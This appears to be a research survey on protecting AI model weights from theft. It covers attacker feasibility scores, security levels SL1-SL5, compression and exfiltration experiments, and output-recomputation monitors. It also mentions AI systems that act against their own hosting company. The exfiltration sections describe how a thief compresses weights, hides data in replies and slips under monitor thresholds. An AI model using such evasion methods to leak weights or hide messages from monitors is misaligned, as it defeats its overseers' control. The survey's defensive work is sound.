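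RAND calls distinct attack routes "independent paths", meaning only that closing one leaves the others open. The routes are probably not statistically independent, because all ten run through the same company, and the quality of its security team affects how hard each one is. Suppose that half of all companies are careful, with a 2% chance of losing the weights through each route, and half are careless, with an 18% chance. The average per route is still 10%, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 18% at a careful company and 86% at a careless one, which averages 52%. The more strongly the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the closer this overall chance gets to 10%.

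Several attack routes can depend on the same weak point. Experts told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people emergency access to almost everything, sometimes including all the encryption keys. An attacker might reach such an account through bribery, deception or a stolen laptop. These count as three routes, but removing the account would weaken all of them. Attempts also affect each other. Staff who notice a failed attack may block later ones, or the attacker may learn from the failure and do better next time.

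RAND's scores can't go into this formula because most of them describe steps rather than complete routes. A thief who needs three steps, each with a 50% chance of working if the previous one did, succeeds 12.5% of the time. The overall chance of theft rises with the number of routes and falls with the number of steps each route requires. RAND doesn't estimate that overall chance, which would require knowing both numbers for a particular company.

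### How reliable the estimates are

The most serious weakness is that nobody outside government can check the scores against results. Testing an estimate of 60–80% would require a record of many attempts and how many succeeded, and no such record is public for weight theft. The experts had some useful experience with other kinds of targets, but no base rate for weight theft.

Some scores may rest on only a few opinions, because most of the 32 experts commented on a minority of the vectors. The table gives one number per cell, without a range or a count of the experts who contributed. Showing the experts a draft may also have pulled their answers towards it, and an expert who left a score unchanged may have agreed with it or had no view.

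Experts' opinions on how hard it is to work out the weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, so RAND's average score of 3 for top states may describe hardly anyone's actual view. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, attackers up to OC3, and the major risk from insiders. They differed much more over physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence, and OC4 and OC5 attackers in general. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, which are also the attackers used to justify the most expensive security.

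RAND describes its table inconsistently. According to the note under it, a score describes an arbitrary attacker from the grade, but according to the accompanying explanation, it describes the attacker best able to do the job. The difference is large for OC3, where the best briber and the best programmer are unlikely to be the same person. The number of vectors that are beyond everyone below OC4 but feasible for states also varies, from eight in RAND's main text to nine in the published scores and about a dozen in the summary. These inconsistencies don't undermine the broad ranking of attackers, but they are a reason not to rely on the difference between a 1 and a 2. RAND does rely on it, because it uses scores above 1 to determine the security level at which protection against a vector begins.

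The estimates for states are probably too low because so much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. They could use that knowledge in their scores but couldn't publish it, and experts without clearances had no access to those cases. RAND also considers it likely that states have methods no outside expert knows about. Its estimates assume that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, so the table understates the risk to a developer whose own government is willing to spy on it at home.

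Some of the people involved had a commercial interest in the subject. Dan Lahav, one of the six authors, co-founded Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, according to the disclosure in Gekker and colleagues. The scores are still worth considering because other experts reviewed them and they rest partly on public cases.

### What has changed since 2024

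RAND grades attackers by their people, time and money, and AI has changed how much hacking they can do with those resources. In 2024, RAND expected AI to help first with targeted deceptive messages, which language models had already begun to automate. By 2026, the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would have bought 11 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, at about $85 each. A real company with active defenders would be harder to attack, but someone with an amateur's money and free time may now have abilities that RAND placed at the professional level.

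RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. It didn't include the discovery of new software flaws, but Gekker and colleagues list help with finding vulnerabilities as one of the main ways AI assists attackers. The scores for zero-days, 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals, are therefore among the most likely to be out of date. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the scores needn't rise at companies that move quickly.

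Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for training techniques, with 20 experts and a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They kept the wording of the five attacker grades and identified 44 attack vectors, including six new ones such as looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. Their participants considered human intelligence the greatest threat. They also rated attacks through open-source software as highly feasible even for amateurs, whereas amateurs score 1 for attacks through outside code in the 2024 table.

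That contrast may reflect a real change, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The later participants answered yes or no for each vector, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually work. Techniques are also easier to take than a file of weights.

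The newer work also considers AI systems that act against the company running them, which none of the 38 vectors in the 2024 list covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants may reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff, and that someone could tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective security priorities. Such a system would be hard to place on RAND's scale because it has an insider's access, may have a professional's skill, and costs the attacker nothing to recruit.

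Neither study gives new scores for the theft of weights. RAND still plans for the most capable attackers, and its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites to keep them out. Better estimates may depend more on governments than on further surveys. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI developers, and their experts ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance among the priorities they considered. Developers, though not the public, could then compare RAND's scores with actual attacks.

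## Security standards written for model weights

RAND based its security requirements on its estimates of what attackers can do. If a grade of attacker has a better than 20% chance of carrying out an attack, the security level with the same number must include protection against it. Bribing staff scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for syndicates and insiders, so protection against bribery becomes a requirement at SL3. Stronger attackers can also do whatever weaker ones can, so each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

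RAND's security levels were meant to give companies and governments a shared vocabulary. By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that tied a model's abilities to safety requirements, but RAND pointed out that outsiders had no common way to judge how much protection a company's measures gave. RAND left the decision about which protection each model needs to whoever assesses that model's danger. It excluded models whose weights are already public, since guarding one copy of those is pointless.

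### The five levels

The third column below applies RAND's rule to the ten attack vectors scored in the previous section. The last column lists typical countermeasures and is much shorter than RAND's full benchmarks.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacks it has to deal with for the first time | Typical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Known software flaws, deception of staff, less secure copies | Prompt updates, accounts limited by role, encrypted files |
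| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone | Zero-days, flaws in machine-learning software | Regular scans, separate networks for the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Bribery | Interfaces that prevent copying, monitoring of staff |
| SL4 | Routine state operations | Planted employees, leaked signals, working out weights from answers | Deeper vetting, shielded rooms, limits on queries |
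| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Military seizure | Isolated networks, a hardware cap on outgoing data, hardened sites |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of measures that any careful software company already takes. A separate RAND list of controls for model weights illustrates the basics. The developer encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, keeps them on secure servers and off laptops, grants access by role, patches the machines, and secures the building with guards and badge readers. It also keeps a checksum of the file, a short value computed from its contents that changes if someone alters the weights. These controls would do little to stop a bribed administrator whose role and badge already give them access.

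At SL3 the company starts to guard against its own staff. RAND's benchmark for this level covers interfaces that let employees use the weights but not copy them. The company also has to monitor what people with access do and separate the systems that hold the weights from the rest of its network, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything.

SL4 requires a company to guard against more kinds of leak. A new engineer may have been working for a foreign intelligence service before applying, and a chip's power use or radio emissions may reveal what it is computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define parallel security levels for training techniques. Their measures for the top two levels include isolated rooms with shielding, and vetting to government standards. They add that a company may need a government's help with some of these measures.

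The promise is more modest at SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The wording is sensible because RAND's experts disagreed most about these attackers and much of the evidence is secret.

### What RAND wanted companies to do first

In 2024, RAND also identified measures it considered urgent, most of which it thought companies could achieve within about a year. To reduce the number of ways to reach the weights, it advised companies to keep fewer copies, store them on a small number of monitored systems, and authorise fewer people to read them. It also advised hardening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model, so that programs that need the model's answers can't be used to copy its weights.

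These measures need no new technology, but companies were slow to adopt them. In *Security*, a talk given a year after RAND's report, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. She co-leads the group that wrote the SL5 standard and deals with the labs regularly, though she gave this as an informal impression. Keeping weights on a laptop defeats most of the other measures, because a thief who steals the laptop doesn't have to break into the data centre.

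RAND also wanted companies to hire outside teams to attack them. A two-week exercise by three consultants is weak evidence that a company meets SL3, even if they fail to get in, because a criminal syndicate can devote far more people and time to an attack. Another of RAND's measures is layered defences, so that a thief who gets past one protection meets a second. This helps much less when both protections depend on the same administrator account.

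The remaining priorities were insider-threat programmes, which look for signs that an employee may steal the weights or help a thief, and confidential computing, which protects the weights while chips are using them. A company can start an insider-threat programme with existing staff and records, but it has less control over how soon it can fully adopt confidential computing, because that depends on what chipmakers sell.

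### From a level to a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is much more specific than a benchmark such as "harden the interfaces". It sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, which companies can adopt in steps, and covers 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects the work to take six to 12 months. In the 2024 table, only 13 of 38 vectors scored 4 or 5 for attackers of this grade, so RAND has presumably revised its list or set a lower bar for "high feasibility".

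RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Many organisations with high security needs already use it, so their staff and auditors know how to read it. Each entry is a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Adapting the catalogue to model weights means choosing the relevant entries, filling in the blanks and adding guidance.

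Thiergart and colleagues adapted the same catalogue for SL5, and five of their controls illustrate the adaptation. RAND's versions for SL3 are presumably less strict, since they only have to stop weaker attackers.

NIST's dual authorisation control (AC-3(2)) requires two people to approve certain actions and lets the organisation decide which. For SL5, the control focuses on operations involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them, and at least one of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither part works alone, which means a thief has to bribe or deceive two people instead of one.

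**Authorised software (CM-7(5)).** This control blocks all software that isn't on an approved list, whereas the usual approach blocks only programs known to be malicious. On machines with direct access to the weights, the SL5 standard allows only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. It also bans interactive coding on those machines, which removes a convenient route for insider attacks but makes legitimate work less convenient.

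For insider-threat programmes (PM-12), NIST recommends combining computer logs with personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and persistent disgruntlement often precede insider crimes. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring that intensifies as a person's access grows. NIST warns that using personnel records this way raises serious privacy concerns, and the standard leaves open whether such monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy law, such as California and Illinois.

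**Personnel screening (PS-3).** Everyone fills in a private version of SF-86, the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for people with the least access and every 13 months for those with the most. But it can only consult sources lawfully open to a private firm, so a well-prepared foreign agent could pass.

**Preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)).** NIST requires the organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test whether it can. The SL5 standard adds an egress limit built into hardware, which should work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Its strength follows from the size of the file:

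time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted outgoing rate

Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Under a hypothetical outbound limit of 10 kilobytes per second, copying it would take about 4.4 years. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, saying the right one depends on the model and the attacker. A 10-kilobyte limit would also allow only a little over 2,000 tokens of plain text per second, enough for about 40 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. If ten sites held the same model, each with its own 10-kilobyte limit, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different tenth from each and finish in just over five months.

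### Why SL5 takes years to prepare

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the standard with security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to run at SL5 now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the switch at three to six months.

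Six months is enough time to change procedures but not to construct a building. The sites the standard describes resemble the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal to one ten-billionth. Builders can't easily add all this to a data centre already full of running machines.

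Chips take even longer to change. The standard requires AI chips that control access to their own memory, so that a hacker who takes over the surrounding server still can't read the weights. Manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so a lab has to ask for them years before the chips go on sale. The lab also needs lead time to recruit, vet and train enough people with the highest internal clearance to guard and operate each site.

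The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in the online edition updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls in ten families, and the March 2026 draft contains the same number. The largest groups cover networks and communications, with 11 controls, and suppliers, with nine. The total is far below the 262 for SL3 because the draft is incomplete. A full SL5 standard would add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines, including the US military's Impact Level 6.

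The target date may still be too late. The standard is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automating its own research, when its model would be most valuable to a rival state. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI that builds its own successor was perhaps one to two years away. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 probably won't be ready in time on the current path. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to speed up the work on hardware, software, staff and facilities.

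Data centres that only run finished models may be easier to protect. RAND argues that a purpose-built SL5 site for inference is possible today with proven technology, using strict partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. Thiergart and colleagues seem to disagree, finding gaps in current AI chips and doubting that long-distance connections between sites can withstand an attack by a state, but they also have to accommodate training and research, which need far more software, people and data around the weights. RAND recommends its design for national security and emergency response, where an operator can accept inconveniences that a mass-market service couldn't.

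### The price in research speed

The SL5 standard puts a lab's model development and training on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network, each confined to one facility, with the egress limit applied at its boundary. Researchers can work on the wider isolated network from other offices, even in San Francisco, if those offices meet the same physical requirements. These ban wireless devices and video calls, and require two authorised people to be present at all times.

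The layout is partly meant to limit the damage to research. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines where code doesn't need full human review. Only work that uses the weights directly, such as training or studying a model's internal workings, has to wait for testing and signing, so the restrictions would most affect the researchers who do it.

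Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves can't have a direct network connection to each other and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites could exchange their training updates by courier once a day, but current methods for large training runs exchange data far more often.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information common in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. She also thought US security clearances took too long, noted that many of the labs' technical staff aren't American citizens, and doubted that engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre. She was unsure whether a lab could keep serving customers at SL5.

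Nobody has published a measurement of how much isolation slows research. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes every research task take 20% longer. In two years the lab would make 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 months of progress, four months less than it would have made otherwise. Epoch AI's higher estimate of the lead that closed models have over open ones is also four months. A lab that isolated itself alone could therefore lose as much ground to its rivals as it feared losing through theft, though rivals under the same rules would slow down too.

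The argument for preparing SL5 without switching it on is that a lab can keep working at full speed until its models are valuable enough to justify the restrictions. But the lab has to recognise that moment at least six months ahead, and switching SL5 on late doesn't bring back weights that a thief has already copied.

It would also be hard to know whether the finished site works. A standard can describe a design in enough detail to build and inspect without showing that it would stop a state from stealing the weights. A realistic test would need something like RAND's top grade of attacker, which no company can hire. Under the current draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's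 deputy security chief contributed to the draft, which makes it more likely to be practical, but according to the acknowledgements, contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

### Protecting what people know

Measures that protect files do little to protect training techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker. They justify the effort by noting that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that acquired a year's worth of techniques could get about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much out of the same chips.

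An important technique may fit into a few lines of code or a spoken sentence, which is too small for an egress limit to stop. A developer can also let staff use the weights through an interface without seeing them, but researchers usually have to understand a technique to work with it. They keep that knowledge when they leave the building, and some of them will eventually work for a competitor.

The main defence at the higher levels is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing the company's research so that few people know how all the parts fit together. ISL1 and ISL2 largely consist of good practice that many developers may already follow. ISL3 adds insider-threat programmes, checks on suppliers and formal rules for classifying information. ISL4 and ISL5 can restrict researchers' travel and communication, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to conflict with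 productivity more than protecting weights does. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues may repeat each other's mistakes or miss a useful combination of ideas.

A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its techniques. It might protect the weights at SL4 and the techniques only at ISL2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights. Guarding the techniques while neglecting the weights makes less sense, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat adequate protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting the techniques.

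## Experiments on moving weights out of a data centre

The hardware egress limit in the SL5 draft relies on weights being far larger than the text a model normally sends out. Karvonen points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) that stolen weights can leave a data centre physically or through its internet connection. Greenblatt suggests in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that a developer might cap uploads so tightly that even someone with full control of the servers couldn't send the weights out over that connection, while customers still received their answers.

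### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs follows from three quantities:

time to steal the weights = size of the file ÷ (compression ratio × usable bandwidth)

The compression ratio is how many times smaller the thief can make the file. The usable bandwidth is how much data per second the thief can send out unnoticed. To make the theft of a 2-terabyte file take at least a year, the defender has to keep hidden traffic below about 63 kilobytes per second. If the thief first compresses the file 16-fold, the limit falls to about 4 kilobytes per second, which is roughly the text 18 users receive at 50 tokens per second each.

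A year is a useful target because open models have recently caught up with closed ones in less time, so the thief would probably end up with a model no better than those anyone can download for free. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about leaks that take months or years. A leak over days or weeks at least gives the security team time to step in. The worst case is a leak that finishes before anyone can react, for instance because 10,000 hacked servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the file.

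### Leaving room for customers

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), give the example of a single wire that lets out 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who used all of it would need 20 days to move a 2-terabyte file, or 30 hours if the file were compressed 16-fold. They estimate that OpenAI sends out roughly a terabyte of text a day, a rate more than 180 times the 63 kilobytes per second in the calculation above.

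Upload limits could still work, because a thief who filled the whole connection would crowd out customers and somebody would notice. But at a large company, a cap on total traffic would delay a thief only briefly. According to a reply in the comments under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a core assumption of the method is that normal outflow and the weights are of comparable size. If outflow is much larger, the defender also has to limit how much of it a thief can use.

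One way to lower the cap is to compress replies before they leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that this favours the defender, because text generally compresses better than weights. The paper also sketches a more drastic arrangement, in which a weaker model writes all the text that customers receive. It sends questions to the most capable model, which answers in a strictly limited number of bits. The cap on the stronger model's output could then be very low, but customers couldn't get prose or code written by that model.

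### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies also compress models, but they need to answer queries quickly, so their chips must be able to use the compressed weights almost directly. A thief has to unpack the file only once and can take days to do it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file can get when unpacking can be this slow. They replaced groups of weights with short codes that stand for similar groups, unpacked the result, and then trained the model further to repair the damage from compression.

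The table compares their method with AQLM, an advanced compression method meant for normal use. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and original score | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | Score, thief's method | Score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
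| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, but the ratio is closer to 14, and the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Repairing the model after compression took a billion tokens of training, about 0.014% of what its developer had used. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed file rather than the repair training.

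The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, and more might have helped. Brown and colleagues nonetheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the unpacked weights matched the originals, because they did not fully evaluate the compressed Llama models. The suggestion is a reason to test bigger models, but the 160-fold estimate is not yet reliable enough to use for planning.

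These ratios also start from 16 bits per parameter, but many companies already store their models in fewer. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 would shrink Kimi K3 by a factor of only 3.5, to about 0.4 terabytes. Under the hypothetical limit of 10 kilobytes per second, the copying time would fall from 4.4 years to about 15 months, if the model still worked after compression. Quality also matters to a thief, because a frontier model that loses 20 points when compressed may be worse than an open model.

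### From compression to the odds of success

To turn ratios into risks, Brown and colleagues model a thief who already controls the servers, can't carry anything out of the building, and has to hide the data in replies to accounts that the thief controls. The model has two formulas:

days needed = compressed size ÷ (data sent per account per day × number of accounts × share of each reply that can hide data)

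chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 accounts (0.2% of 100 million users), up to a tenth of each reply available for hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The results below use the upper values and the paper's 32-fold compression, which is higher than any level in the quality tests above.

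| What each account receives daily | Days, full file | Days, compressed | Success, full file | Success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 | 3.7 | 89% | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 | 0.19 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 0.16 | 0.005 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Compressing the weights matters most when a service sends only text, because it can give an otherwise hopeless attack a reasonable chance of success. A thief has little need for compression if the service sends images or speech.

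The odds of success depend heavily on the chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues chose rather than measured. They used 0.1% per day, which means a company would take nearly three years on average to notice the thief. At 1% per day, the compressed text-only theft would succeed about 15% of the time instead of 83%. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't account for a more active thief being easier to detect. The number of days a theft would take is therefore more informative than its odds of success.

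### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress by retraining a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty for weights that follow similar patterns, since compression exploits those patterns. After retraining on 100 million tokens, compression was only 3–10% less effective, and the results were noisy. Even at the upper end, that would add less than three weeks to the 188-day theft.

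They also tested weights that keep changing, which Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed in 2023. Parts of a language model use only the product of two tables of weights. A server can transform one table and apply the reverse transformation to the other. This changes the stored numbers but not the product or the model's answers. If the server does this at regular intervals, pieces that a thief copies on different days shouldn't fit together.

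However, a thief can use the unchanged product to bring the pieces back into a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and got it working inside a smaller model after a few dozen training steps. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder, so a thief may still need some effort to overcome the defence. Adding noise to the weights made recovery less accurate, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and Brown and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could filter the noise out.

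Brown and colleagues prefer the forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Computing it takes a tenth of a second on one chip. They encoded a 128-bit message with an error-correcting code, spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer, and could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The thief's repair training in the compression experiment used 800 times as many tokens, and the paper reports no test of whether the watermark survives that compression or a deliberate attempt to remove it. A watermark also helps only after the theft, and only if the developer can inspect the stolen weights. The developer could inspect weights that a criminal posted online, but not weights that an intelligence service kept to itself.

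### Checking replies by recomputing them

If the weights are hard to protect this way, the defender can try to reduce the share of each reply that can hide data. In 2024, Karvonen proposed a filter that uses a second language model to flag text to which it assigns a low probability. The filter would catch raw data, but a careful attacker can hide a message in sentences that read naturally.

Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the model would have produced the reply. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. Those numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should be able to reproduce the choice. To hide a message, a compromised server has to pick some tokens that differ from the ones this process would choose.

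The system keeps a secure log of every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample from the log and recomputes which token the model should have produced at each position. If the differences exceed what benign errors would explain, the security team investigates.

Honest errors occur because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this affected about 2% of tokens. The checking program therefore estimates how plausible each token is, given the seed and a little noise. It accepts plausible tokens as safe. It labels an implausible token "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top before the random numbers were applied, and "dangerous" otherwise.

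Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most information anyone could hide without triggering the check, rather than measuring how often it caught particular attacks. To do this, they counted how many different tokens the check would have accepted at each position. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the result was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with false alarms on about 0.01% of honest tokens. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

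The 200-fold slowdown is relative to having no restriction, when a thief could send pure gibberish. Brown and colleagues instead imagine a thief who already writes plausible text and hides about 3.6 bits in each token. With Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, the check would limit that thief to about 0.09 bits per token (0.5% of the maximum), a slowdown of about 40-fold. The compressed text-only theft would then take more than 20 years instead of 188 days. The check covers only text, so images and speech would need a different one.

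Checking seems to require little extra computing, although Rinberg and colleagues give no figure from a working service. Writing a reply takes one step per token, whereas the checker can process a finished reply in a single pass, which uses the chips three to five times more efficiently. The checker also needs only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, 460 randomly chosen replies have a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and 12,460 have the same chance of including at least 100. Checking 1% of a company's traffic would add about a third of a percent or less to its computing.

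Keeping the checker trustworthy may be harder than paying for it. An attacker can defeat the system by controlling the checker, the log or the seeds, or by knowing which replies the checker will sample. The checker also needs its own copy of the weights, which conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few copies. That copy is easier to guard than most, because the checker serves no customers and has to send out little more than its results.

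### False alarms over many replies

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one flagged token if errors are independent. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day and checks 1% of it would get more than 200,000 flags daily. Rinberg and colleagues left it to each company to decide how to combine the flags.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much depends on that decision. They first tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. In runs of 250 replies, this policy flagged nearly all the honest traffic. It also missed a simple attack that used only tokens the model had ranked near the top, which count as suspicious rather than dangerous.

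Their alternative adds up weak evidence over many replies. For each reply, the monitor notes whether any token differs from the recomputed one at a position where the contest wasn't close, since honest errors are rare there. It then updates a running score:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the reply contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The stake λ depends only on earlier replies and is zero unless they have contained such differences more often than q. The monitor averages seven versions of the score, each with a different definition of "close". On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that q is wrong gives a total false-alarm risk of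 at most 1%.

The researchers tested four models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 1,000 resampled runs for each setting. The monitor raised no false alarms and caught the simple attacker, who can't see the seeds, in every run, typically within 6 to 14 replies.

An attacker who knows the seeds can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest errors also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught this attacker at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but only 5.6% of the time at 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attacker, even at 0.030 bits per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B, the other model with poor results, make honest errors more often. Both are mixtures of experts, like Kimi K3. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design causes the poor results, but a company with a mixture-of-experts model would want to test the monitor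 on that model before relying on it.

The missed leaks may not matter much for bulk theft. At 0.03 bits per token, the thief with 200,000 text-only accounts would need about 60 years to get the compressed file out. But that rate is enough to steal a small secret such as an encryption key. A 128-bit key would fit into about nine replies of 500 tokens, and a thief could use it to read an encrypted backup copied from somewhere less well protected.

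Developers can make such attacks harder by keeping the seeds away from the servers that run the model. They can also stop giving customers each token's probability, which the receiver in these experiments needed to decode the message. To set q for the monitor, the company needs a period of traffic known to be honest, and it has to repeat this whenever a change in the model, the hardware or the kind of questions affects the error rate. If a thief is already inside during that period, the company will set q as though the theft were normal traffic.

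### Disks and growing traffic

None of these measures stops someone from carrying a disk out of the data centre. Brown and colleagues exclude thieves with physical access from their threat model, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals hardware or leaks data through signals such as the timing of replies. A tight egress limit therefore makes guards, searches and two-person rules more important, because carrying the weights out becomes faster than sending them over the network.

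The experiments also used models much smaller than those most worth stealing. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest model in the monitoring tests. Nobody has published tests of how well a frontier model works after extreme compression or how often its honest replies fail a recomputation check.

Legitimate traffic is growing too. If customers receive twice as much data, the cap has to double, and the time needed to steal a file of the same size halves. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and speech, with a tight limit on the data passing between them, so that a thief on the language model's servers could use only its text output to get data out. This wouldn't work for a model that generates images and speech itself, because it would need a higher limit.

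## Experiments on protecting weights while a model runs

Limits on outgoing data slow down a thief who can already read the weights. Developers would rather stop someone who breaks into a server from reading them at all. Encrypting the stored file doesn't prevent this, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. An ordinary server keeps the decrypted weights in memory for as long as it serves customers, and an attacker with administrator rights can copy them from there.

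### How confidential computing works

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the parts of confidential computing work together on a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA's AI chips (GPUs).

The model's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the physical server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a hardware key that the server's operating system never receives. A cloud administrator can still switch the virtual machine off, but anyone who copies its memory gets only encrypted data.

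The next step is attestation, a signed proof of which code is running. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU also produces a signed report. The developer checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If these checks pass, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights. The weights then travel over encrypted links from the processor to the GPU and between GPUs in the same system.

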